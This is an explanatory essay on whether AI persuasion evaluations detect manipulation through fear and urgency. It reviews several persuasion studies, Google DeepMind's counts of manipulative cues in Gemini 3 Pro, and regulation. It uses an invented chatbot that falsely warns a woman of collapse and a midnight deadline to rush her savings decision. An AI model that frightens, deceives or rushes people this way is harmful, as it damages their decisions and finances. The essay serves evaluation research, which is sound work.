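# Testing whether AI persuasion evaluations capture manipulation through fear and urgency

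## What persuasion evaluations measure and how fear and urgency differ

A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI system can change what people believe or do. Researchers run most of these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some AI companies use the results when they judge how risky a model is. Usually, a participant states an opinion on a scale, talks with the model, and states the opinion again. The researchers then compare the change with the change in a control group that didn't have the conversation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that large experiments in 2025 traced the effect largely to the facts and evidence in the models' messages. This finding doesn't show whether the same tests would detect a system that persuades people by frightening or rushing them.

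Two invented conversations show the difficulty. In both, a woman of 58 has £40,000 in a broad share fund and asks a chatbot what to do with it. She doesn't mention that she will need most of the money next year. The chatbot advises her to move all of it into a fund that holds only young technology companies, which is bad advice for her because she can't wait out a fall in the price. In one conversation, the chatbot gives the fund's true ten-year record, explains why such companies sometimes grow quickly, and admits when she asks that she could lose a quarter of her money in a bad year. In the other, it falsely tells her that her current fund is about to collapse, that people her age are losing their homes, and that transfers close at midnight.

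Before and after each conversation, a researcher asks her to rate how good an idea the move is, from 0 to 100. If she answers 30 before and 70 after both conversations, the researcher records the same 40-point shift twice and can't tell the two apart. The belief question could also miss most of what happened in the alarming conversation. She might answer 45, still doubtful, and transfer the money anyway because midnight is close and doing nothing feels riskier. Or she might answer 70 while she is frightened and 35 the next morning, after the money has gone.

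The advice is the same in both conversations so that the method can be judged separately from the result. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, contrasts a model that gives facts and improves someone's health decision with one that uses fear and makes the decision worse. The contrast is easy to grasp, but the method and the result change together, so a reader cannot tell which makes the second model manipulative.

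### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) narrow this slightly to influence that a person could at least in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which works through "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Within persuasion, they distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

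Under their definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour; it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information; and it does so in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because these effects only have to be likely, an evaluator can classify an output as manipulative even if it doesn't affect the particular person who reads it.

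On this scheme, deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation isn't deceptive, because someone can play on a person's emotions without lying. Fact-checking the transcript would therefore catch the false midnight deadline, but not every manipulative message.

El-Sayed and colleagues then group the ways a model can persuade under six headings: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and alteration of the choice environment. They rank deception and manipulative strategies highest for risk of harm. The manipulative strategies are the closest their paper comes to a checklist of manipulative cues, meaning tactics that a reader could mark in a message.

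| Strategy | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Social conformity pressure | Suggesting that friends, or most of society, would disapprove of a choice |
| Stimulation of negative emotions | Appeals to guilt; fearmongering, which exaggerates or fabricates dangers |
| Gaslighting | Trying to destabilise a person's sense of reality |
| Alienation or othering | Setting "us" against "them" |
| Scapegoating | Unfairly blaming a person or group, often with an appeal to fear |
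| Threats | Expressing an intention to cause harm or loss, or to withhold a benefit |
| Unsubstantiated guarantees and illusions of reward | Promising an outcome or a reward in order to tempt someone |

Several rows cover fear. Someone making a threat says they will cause the harm themselves, whereas a fearmonger describes harm that will come from elsewhere. False deadlines have no row and are not listed under any of the other five headings. El-Sayed and colleagues offer the list as a starting point, and the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues later counted do include false urgency or scarcity. Still, an evaluator who built a count from the 2024 list alone would mark the collapsing fund and the lost homes, but would catch the midnight deadline only if another category, such as deception, covered it.

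Philosophers have not agreed on what makes all these tactics manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes problems with each version of the popular idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, the idea covers very little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis as people imagine them. In one of the entry's examples, a man fixes a woman's attention on something she fears about her own plan and heightens that fear until she drops the plan. The strict version does not count this as manipulation because she has still deliberated. Taken loosely, to cover any non-rational influence, the idea condemns too much. It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new. A further version requires the influence to be hidden,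 which would exclude nagging, guilt trips and deadlines because they are all in plain view.

The rival accounts treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure. On the trickery account, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. The entry describes a version by the philosopher Robert Noggle in which an emotion is faulty when it does not suit the situation. On the pressure account, the manipulator attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing without quite forcing the person, as when a doctor makes it plain to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Making someone fear an invented collapse fits the trickery account well. Urgency can fit either account, since a false deadline is a trick, while repeated reminders that time is running out are closer to pressure.

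A workable definition for testing has to cover both. The most useful one is broad and defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This definition has to be stretched to cover some cases. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulators use a person's reasoning against them, as the chatbot does with the woman with the savings. If transfers really did close at midnight and her fund really was collapsing, hurrying would be sensible. She can still reason, but the chatbot has given her false information and taken away the time she might have used to check it.

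Many accounts of manipulation require an intent to lead someone astray, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. Some philosophers drop this requirement. Others say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or ask whether the designer was careless. An evaluation can proceed without settling this question because El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by a model's outputs and their likely effects.

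### When fear is a reasonable response

A serious objection to counting fear as a mark of manipulation is that some things are dangerous, and a person who feels no fear of them has misjudged the situation. El-Sayed and colleagues accept the general point that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account. An evaluation that penalised every frightening sentence would penalise a model for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

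A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to move people towards a recommended action, whether or not they feel afraid. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, reduces such messages to a single form: X is something to fear, so do Y to prevent X. Simpson's two examples are that smoking kills, so people should stop smoking, and that vaccines can cause autism, so parents should not vaccinate their children. The two messages may have the same emotional force, but the evidence supports only the first premise. Smoking kills about half of long-term smokers, and a fifty-year study of British doctors found that stopping at 60 gained smokers about three years of life and stopping at 30 about ten. Research on vaccines and autism has found no link. Simpson considers an appeal to fear fallacious when the fear is baseless or out of proportion to the truth of the claim.

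The smoking message depends on two premises, that the danger is real and that the recommended action would avert it. Even if the woman's present fund were at risk, moving her money into a more volatile fund would not protect it, and that alone would make the appeal fail.

Exaggeration is harder to catch than falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues describe fearmongering that repeats a minor danger until it seems large, or presents isolated incidents as a trend. Every sentence in such a conversation may be true, so a judge who marks one message at a time could pass every message and miss the overall exaggeration.

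A fear appeal can also be manipulative because of its timing, even if the danger is real and the message describes it accurately. A flood warning leaves no time for a second opinion because the flood is about to arrive. But a salesman who mentions a real risk and demands an answer before the customer can call anyone has set the deadline himself, and it helps him by preventing the customer from checking. So a fear appeal is manipulative when the danger or the remedy is false, when the message exaggerates the danger, or when the speaker times the message to stop the person from checking it. Judging any of these requires knowledge of facts outside the transcript, which a count of alarming words doesn't provide.

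### Differences that a single score can hide

Researchers measure fear appeals and felt fear in separate ways. A rater can find a fear appeal by reading the text, but felt fear is an emotional state and has to be measured in the person. The two often don't match. A lurid warning may bore its reader, and a dry sentence about a 40 per cent fall in share prices may terrify someone who retires next month. The reader may also feel some other emotion, with different results. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which anger sometimes led people to argue back, while guilt made them more likely to agree. A study that counts fear appeals and finds no effect on belief is therefore little evidence about the effects of fear, unless it also confirmed that some participants were afraid.

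Urgency cues and time pressure are similarly distinct. An urgency cue is a statement that a person must act soon, whether or not a real limit exists. Time pressure is a limit on decision time that the person feels as a constraint. The chatbot's midnight deadline is an urgency cue, and the woman could ignore it and lose nothing. An experimenter who gives participants sixty seconds to answer imposes a limit without any persuasive message about it. Results from one do not necessarily apply to the other, because people can disbelieve a stated deadline, while an enforced limit applies regardless of what they believe.

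The participant may also have felt the emotion before reading the message. People bring worries to a chatbot, and El-Sayed and colleagues say that the audience's mental state and the timing of a message affect whether persuasion succeeds. They suggest that fearmongering may work more easily on someone prone to anxiety, and they describe a model that could identify highly neurotic users and send them frightening messages. Suppose a participant rates her fear at 80 out of 100 after the conversation. If her fear was at 20 beforehand, the model probably frightened her, but if it was already at 80, the model may have exploited her fear without causing any of it. These cases call for different safeguards, and a single rating at the end cannot distinguish them.

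Harm can also be divided into what El-Sayed and colleagues call "outcome harm", which results from what the person was persuaded of, and "process harm", which results from the manner of persuading and chiefly affects the person's autonomy. The woman's two conversations carry the same outcome harm, a badly placed £40,000, but only the alarming one carries process harm. Process harm can also occur without outcome harm, as when a chatbot invents a scare to get someone to see a doctor they did need to see. Whether that is wrong is disputed. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some independent right. An evaluator who reports a count of manipulative cues as a measure of harm has taken a side in this dispute and ought to say so.

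Researchers measure the two harms through propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how far its messages change beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition. Both measures are needed because a model might use fear in every reply without influencing anyone, or influence almost everyone by using it once at the right moment in a long conversation. Efficacy also includes the effect of honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues give this as their reason for calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", though they call it manipulative efficacy elsewhere in the same paper.

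### Construct validity

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it. The review advises benchmark designers to define the phenomenon precisely, state which aspects they leave out, and measure its components separately where it has several, as persuasion does.

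Evaluators can largely check whether a persuasion evaluation captures fear and urgency by asking whether its score would change if a model became more persuasive only through those tactics.

A developer could retrain a model to be much better at alarming and rushing people while keeping its facts and arguments exactly as good as before. A propensity count would rise only if the model used more of the listed cues, so it would not detect more skilful use of the same number of cues or a tactic missing from the list. Asking people about their beliefs before and after would detect the change if frightened people reported new beliefs, but not if they acted while still in doubt. A test that instructs the model to use only factual argument would not detect the change, because the model would never use its new ability.

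A belief-change score would also rise if only the model's arguments improved, so a rise is weak evidence of manipulation. A steady score is also weak evidence that manipulation has not increased. Suppose, for simplicity, that the effects of argument and alarm add together. The old model shifts beliefs by 10 points, all through argument. A later version is less accurate and more menacing, and it shifts beliefs by 6 points through argument and 4 through alarm. The total is still 10, so a developer who tracked only the total would report no change.

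## Checking what an existing evaluation can detect

The design of a persuasion study limits what it can find. An evaluator can read the methods before the results and work out whether the study could have detected fear or urgency. Eight questions cover most of this check.

- What is the topic, and what could the participant lose? Fear needs a threat to something the person cares about. Someone discussing voting reform with a chatbot has much less to lose than the woman with £40,000.
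- Which tactics may the model use? The answer is usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that researchers give a model before a conversation starts. A prompt that asks for facts or good manners discourages most frightening messages.
- Did the researchers measure what participants felt, or only what the messages contained?
- How much time did participants have, and who set the limit?
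- Is the outcome a belief, an intention or an act?
- Could participants check what the model told them? A false deadline works less well on someone who can ring the fund manager.
- When did the last measurement take place? An immediate one may catch a fear that passes by morning. One taken months later may miss a decision that the person has already made and regretted.
- Who is missing? Consent forms and screening questions can keep anxious people out, and someone who closes the window because a message upset them may leave no final answer.

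### The main studies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK took part, most of them in conversations with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, none of which asked for fear or urgency. Six named a technique: providing information, telling stories, appealing to social norms, using the rhetoric of parliamentary debate, tying the position to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The seventh let the model choose among these techniques, and the eighth told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

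An overlapping team ran two further studies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models persuaded people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

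*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with people.

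| Question | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions, 2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues, experts, 2026 | Lin and colleagues | Hölbling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and stakes | UK political issues | Real petitions; small donations | Ten UK policies; a £1 bonus | Elections and one ballot measure | Politics, health, propaganda, a quiz |
| Tactics | Eight prompts, none for fear or urgency | Eight strategies, including outrage and anticipated regret | Information only, for the AI | Positive and respectful in the election trials, with or without facts | Not compared |
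| Felt emotion | No result on fear | Self-rated emotional activation | Ratings of the partner; emotional activation in the donation trial | Tactics coded from transcripts, including anger but not fear | Almost never measured |
| Time | 2–10 turns; 9 minutes on average | 2–10 turns; 7 minutes on average | 2–10 turns; median 14 minutes, or 10 for donations | 3–5 rounds | Single messages or conversations |
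| Outcome | Agreement, 0–100 | Signing, donating, support | Agreement; money donated | Candidate preference, stated vote | Ten attitude results, one intention, one behaviour |
| Checking | Researchers checked claims afterwards | Participants could abandon the form | Researchers checked claims afterwards | Researchers checked statements afterwards | Not compared |
| Last measurement | Immediate; one month for some | Immediate | Immediate; then 4.5 to 10 months | Immediate; about 41 days in the US | Mostly immediate |
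| Who is missing | People who failed a writing test; under 4% dropped out | People who failed an attention check; 3–4% dropped out | People who failed an engagement check; 3.5–5% dropped out | About 6% dropped out in the US | Studies with no human comparison |

None of these studies reports how afraid participants were, and none set them a deadline for deciding. Their results therefore can't be read as a comparison between information and fear, which the studies weren't designed to make.

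The meta-analysis is the least useful here. It found almost no difference between models and people, with a pooled effect of 0.02 standard deviations, but its search ended in May 2025 and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison with expert debaters has superseded that result for text conversations. A pooled comparison of models with people also can't identify which tactic worked. Hölbling and colleagues make the related criticism that researchers in the field almost always report outcomes without measuring the psychological processes behind them.

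### Is information what persuades?

The information prompt was the most persuasive in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the bare instruction by only 1.4 points, and appeals to moral values did worse than the bare instruction. The researchers also counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could examine. Prompts that produced more of these claims generally persuaded more. The correlation was 0.76, though with so few prompts the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim went with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

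Hackenburg and colleagues got more direct evidence by holding a model to roughly the length and pace of human debaters, who wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under them, the model's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by six or seven.

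However, the restriction changed both the number of claims and the time participants had to think of objections. They waited a minute and a half for each short message instead of receiving 300 words at once. The researchers acknowledge that the longer, faster messages may have left participants less time to object, but reply that poorly examined opinions usually fade faster, whereas the models' effects lasted at least as well as the humans' did. This is reasonable but indirect evidence that participants weren't just overwhelmed. A trial that varied message length and delay separately would give stronger evidence.

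In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the facts, which cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78 per cent in Poland. They instructed the model to stay "positive, and respectful", to rely on analogies and metaphors, and to avoid reason-based persuasion. One message compared a candidate to a skilled gardener tending the economy. The experiment therefore shows that facts and arguments persuade voters more than polite metaphors do, but it does not test fear, because frightening voters would have broken the model's instructions.

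The researchers then had two language models code the transcripts for 27 strategies. The list includes stimulating anger and being pushy, but has no category for fear or false deadlines. The word "fear" appears only in the definition of stimulating enthusiasm, as something to avoid.

#### What counts as information

In these studies, "information" usually means a statement that someone could check, whether or not it is true. A fact-checker could check all three of the alarming chatbot's falsehoods, so researchers counting claims would probably record three pieces of information. If the woman then changed her mind, they would attribute the change to information, even though fear may have caused it.

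The problem is larger because false claims do not seem to persuade less than true ones, and people do not seem to notice them. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

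Fabrication may not be persuasive in itself, though. The 2025 study included a model instructed to fabricate information, and it persuaded no better than one with the ordinary information prompt. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is a weak test. The instruction also left the subject of the fabrications open. A false warning about someone's savings is likely to frighten them, unlike a false statistic about rail fares. An evaluator with access to the transcripts could code each claim for both accuracy and whether it describes a threat to the reader.

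#### Beliefs and actions

The petition study gives the clearest reason to doubt that information explains all of AI's persuasive effect. Of its eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

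Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most petition signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in their first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in their second. With so few conditions, a moderate relationship is still possible, but these results give little reason to assume that a belief score predicts behaviour. Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. A belief scale would barely register the effect on these supporters. A false deadline might work similarly, by hurrying people who are already inclined to act.

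The study provides less evidence about fear than its list of strategies might suggest. "Emotional activation" meant stirring empathy and moral outrage through vivid images of injustice. "Anticipated regret" meant getting people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing, which is unpleasant but isn't a threat. Both produced more signatures than the issue-information prompt and fewer than the best three strategies. The information prompt included an instruction to make a case for the "importance and urgency of the cause", so the condition meant to represent information also contained some urgency.

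In the donation trial, by contrast, a model used facts about what a small gift to Save the Children achieves, and people gave the charity 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional canvassers increased giving by 6.6 points. So the right kind of information can change behaviour as well as opinion. But no second AI condition used a different tactic, so the trial can't show that facts worked better than alarm would have.

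### The case that argument dominates

There are good reasons to think that information is a more effective tactic than fear, at least on political questions. These studies didn't test fear, but that isn't evidence that fear is powerful.

Models told only to be persuasive were free to frighten people, and they were less persuasive than models that supplied facts. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. They used it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For the open models that the researchers had trained only for ordinary conversation, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and about one factual claim per conversation. This method would have had some chance of finding frightening replies if they had worked better.

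Human persuaders had even more freedom and a strong motive to use it. In the comparison with experts, they reported relying more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and the models outperformed them by 6 points. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 papers, notes that earlier research didn't find information to be the dominant strategy when people persuade each other. Perhaps models differ because they can produce so much of it.

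The weakness these arguments share is that a tactic has to occur before anyone can measure it. The reward model could only select from replies that the first model had written, and a chatbot discussing planning law may never write a frightening one. The reward model was also trained on changes in stated opinion, so nothing in its training rewarded replies that made people act while still in doubt. Lin and colleagues' analysis identified evidence as one of the best predictors of persuasion, but manipulative tactics were too rare in the transcripts for a statistical model to estimate their effect well. Google DeepMind's trial is more relevant because its researchers counted fear and urgency cues directly.

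These studies support a fairly narrow conclusion. When a model discusses politics with paid participants and researchers ask for their opinions a few minutes later, supplying more claims usually persuades people more effectively than the other techniques tested. Evaluators can rely on that result, but the studies don't provide evidence that it also applies to a frightened person making a financial or medical decision.

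### From the laboratory to the world

Researchers also disagree about how much these effects matter outside a trial. An effect of ten points is large for political communication, and if chatbots produced it routinely, we might expect to see it in elections. Sceptics reply that few people would have such a conversation unless someone paid them. Participants in the comparison with experts typically spent 14 minutes in sustained discussion, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe those conditions as hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also cite work arguing that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each reader. On that view, a campaign gains more from reaching more people than from using a more persuasive chatbot.

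Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as another reason for caution. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, since some people may have resisted because of the warning and others may have listened more politely than they would at home.

Effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation trial, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. Older results look more durable. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month, and in the American election trial about a third remained after 41 days. The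 shorter delay may account for much of the difference.

But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some of them talk about politics. Campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would fade after a single one, although nobody has yet shown this. Telling readers that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, so greater awareness may not offer much protection.

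Both sides mainly argue about political opinion, and their reasons apply only partly to fear and urgency. The shortage of attention matters less when the person has come to the chatbot with a problem, as the woman with the savings did. Fading also matters less, because if she moves her money before midnight, it does little to help her that her opinion of the fund later returns to normal. A trial in a low-stakes setting could therefore overstate the lasting effect of a political argument and understate the harm from a single rushed decision.

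The way participants were recruited may lower the estimate further. Everyone in these studies had signed up for paid research and, in most cases, passed a check on their attention or writing, so the samples probably include few people in the middle of a panic about money or health. Few participants are likely to have left because they were distressed, since dropout after the conversation began was at most about 6 per cent in any of the studies.

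### What developers and regulators require

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3, released in September 2025, introduced a level for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 kept it. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Most of the studies in the table cover only part of this. They measure beliefs more often than behaviour, and the stakes for participants are low.

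By contrast, in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. It kept biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may stop a propaganda campaign once somebody notices it, but they don't require anyone to find out before release whether a new model is better at frightening people than the last one.

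Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, regardless of what a company chooses to track. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

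A belief score doesn't establish any of these conditions. To argue that the alarming chatbot broke the rule, an investigator would want the transcript, evidence that the woman could no longer weigh the choice properly, a comparison with what similar people did without the false warnings, and an estimate of her losses. An evaluation that measured felt fear, time pressure and actual decisions would supply much of this.

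The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists four risks that signatories must always assess, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to consider manipulation for its most capable models in Europe even though its own framework stopped tracking persuasion. The code describes the risk in terms of persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. It doesn't mention fear or urgency, and it lets developers choose the outcome measure. A company could therefore submit a trial of political opinions as evidence about manipulation, and the regulator would need to ask which tactics the model was allowed to use.

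## Interpreting Google DeepMind's counts of fear and urgency tactics

Of these studies, Google DeepMind's trial comes closest to testing fear and urgency, because the researchers told a model to use manipulative cues and then counted how often it used them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. People who talked to the model often moved towards the position it argued for, but in conversations about policy they were less likely to move if it had appealed to fear. This result doesn't show that fear fails to persuade or that a model's frightening messages do little harm, because the researchers did not choose at random who received them.

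### How the trial worked

Each participant began by rating a position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three conditions of about equal size. In two of them, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. Under explicit steering, the researchers told the model to pursue the goal with manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they didn't ask for the cues and told the model not to deceive the person or invent misinformation. Participants in the third condition had no conversation and turned over cards containing mostly one-sided arguments. Everyone then gave a final rating and had two chances to act on it, through a free "in-principle" commitment and a "monetary" one that cost money.

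The policy studies used three issues in each country, including high-speed rail in the UK and work requirements for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Participants could afterwards sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus, or its local equivalent. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could then ask to speak to a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups that asked for donations.

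Akbulut and colleagues recorded belief change in two ways, depending on where the person started. If someone started neutral or already leaned the model's way, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. If they started on the other side, it counted as flipped when they crossed the midpoint. These thresholds discard some information. On a policy question, someone who moves from 51 to 49 counts as flipped, while someone who moves from 95 to 55 does not.

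The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
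| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, both AI conditions beat the cards on both belief measures and produced more petition signatures and more staked bonuses. The health results are mixed, and people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model strengthened their beliefs less often than people who read cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it duller to talk to, and that the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews, may have been unusually persuasive.

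The cards are also a poor substitute for a message without fear. The American cards against Medicaid work requirements warn that millions of people would lose their insurance, and the British cards against live facial recognition mention innocent people in jail. Any advantage the conversation has over the cards therefore shows what it added to arguments that were sometimes already alarming.

### What the two steering conditions can show

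The comparison between the two steering conditions is more useful for judging manipulation, because the researchers assigned them at random. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the instructions. Explicit steering had a statistically significant advantage in three of the table's 12 comparisons, which were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. The two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the six behavioural outcomes or any of the four policy outcomes.

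Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make a model more successful. That conclusion is fair, but the result provides little evidence about fear in particular, because the explicit instructions changed the use of several cues at once, and some may have made the model more successful while others made it less so. The other condition also prohibited deception, so the two groups differed in more than their exposure to cues.

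The policy result is also imprecise. Explicit steering flipped 49 per cent of opponents, and non-explicit steering flipped 46 per cent. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 3 points fewer flips under explicit steering to about 10 points more. The comparison could therefore have missed a gain of several points, which would matter to anyone running a campaign.

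The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their counting method only there. So the three results in which explicit steering made a difference all come from topics where nobody counted the cues. Those differences may reflect fear about money or health, but they may equally reflect false promises about a fund or a supplement.

#### The measures of behaviour

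The behavioural tasks would miss some of the harm that fear and urgency might cause. Participants in the policy studies saw a petition that matched their final rating. Someone who ended at 45, still slightly against a policy that the model supported, saw a petition opposing it. They couldn't sign a petition for the policy, so the study couldn't detect whether a frightening message might have pushed them to sign one despite their doubts. The finance studies had a similar limit, since people could stake the bonus only on the split of funds they had just chosen.

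Asking for an adviser is an even less suitable measure. The researchers counted it as a commitment to the chosen option, which makes sense if the person wants help carrying out a plan. But for the woman with £40,000, calling an adviser would have been the best protection against the alarming chatbot. If false urgency works by stopping people from getting a second opinion, successful manipulation would lead fewer people to ask for an adviser, and the researchers would record it as a failure to persuade.

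### What the counts include

Under explicit steering, 30.3 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's responses contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, which gave the model a persuasive goal but no instruction to use the cues, 8.8 per cent did. The three most frequent cues in both conditions were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group.

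These are percentages of responses, so the share of conversations containing at least one cue must be higher. If cues occurred independently, 84 per cent of five-response conversations would contain at least one under explicit steering, and 37 per cent would without it. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Still, many people in the non-explicit group must have seen some manipulation, and many in the explicit group may have seen little of any one kind, which reduces the contrast between the groups.

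The definitions also affect the counts. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear only where the model exaggerates or invents a danger, so conversations without a recorded appeal may still include accurate warnings that frightened people. Their definition of false urgency is looser, covering any pressure to act that works by "emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". It does not require the deadline to be false, so a judge following the wording could mark a true reminder that a consultation closes on Friday as false urgency.

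Counts of fear and urgency tactics describe only the chatbot's messages. After the conversation, participants rated whether the chatbot was knowledgeable, balanced, engaging, repetitive, enjoyable, helpful and easy to understand, and whether its main priority was helping them decide. The researchers did not ask whether participants felt afraid or hurried.

#### How accurate is the AI judge?

Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model, prompted with a few examples, to mark the cues. To check this judge, they collected 5,401 annotations from crowdworkers, and more from outside experts and their own team, on 499 responses. On clear examples that professors had labelled, the judge was right 94.8 per cent of the time. Of its flags, 92.8 per cent were correct (precision), and it caught 93.8 per cent of the real cues (recall).

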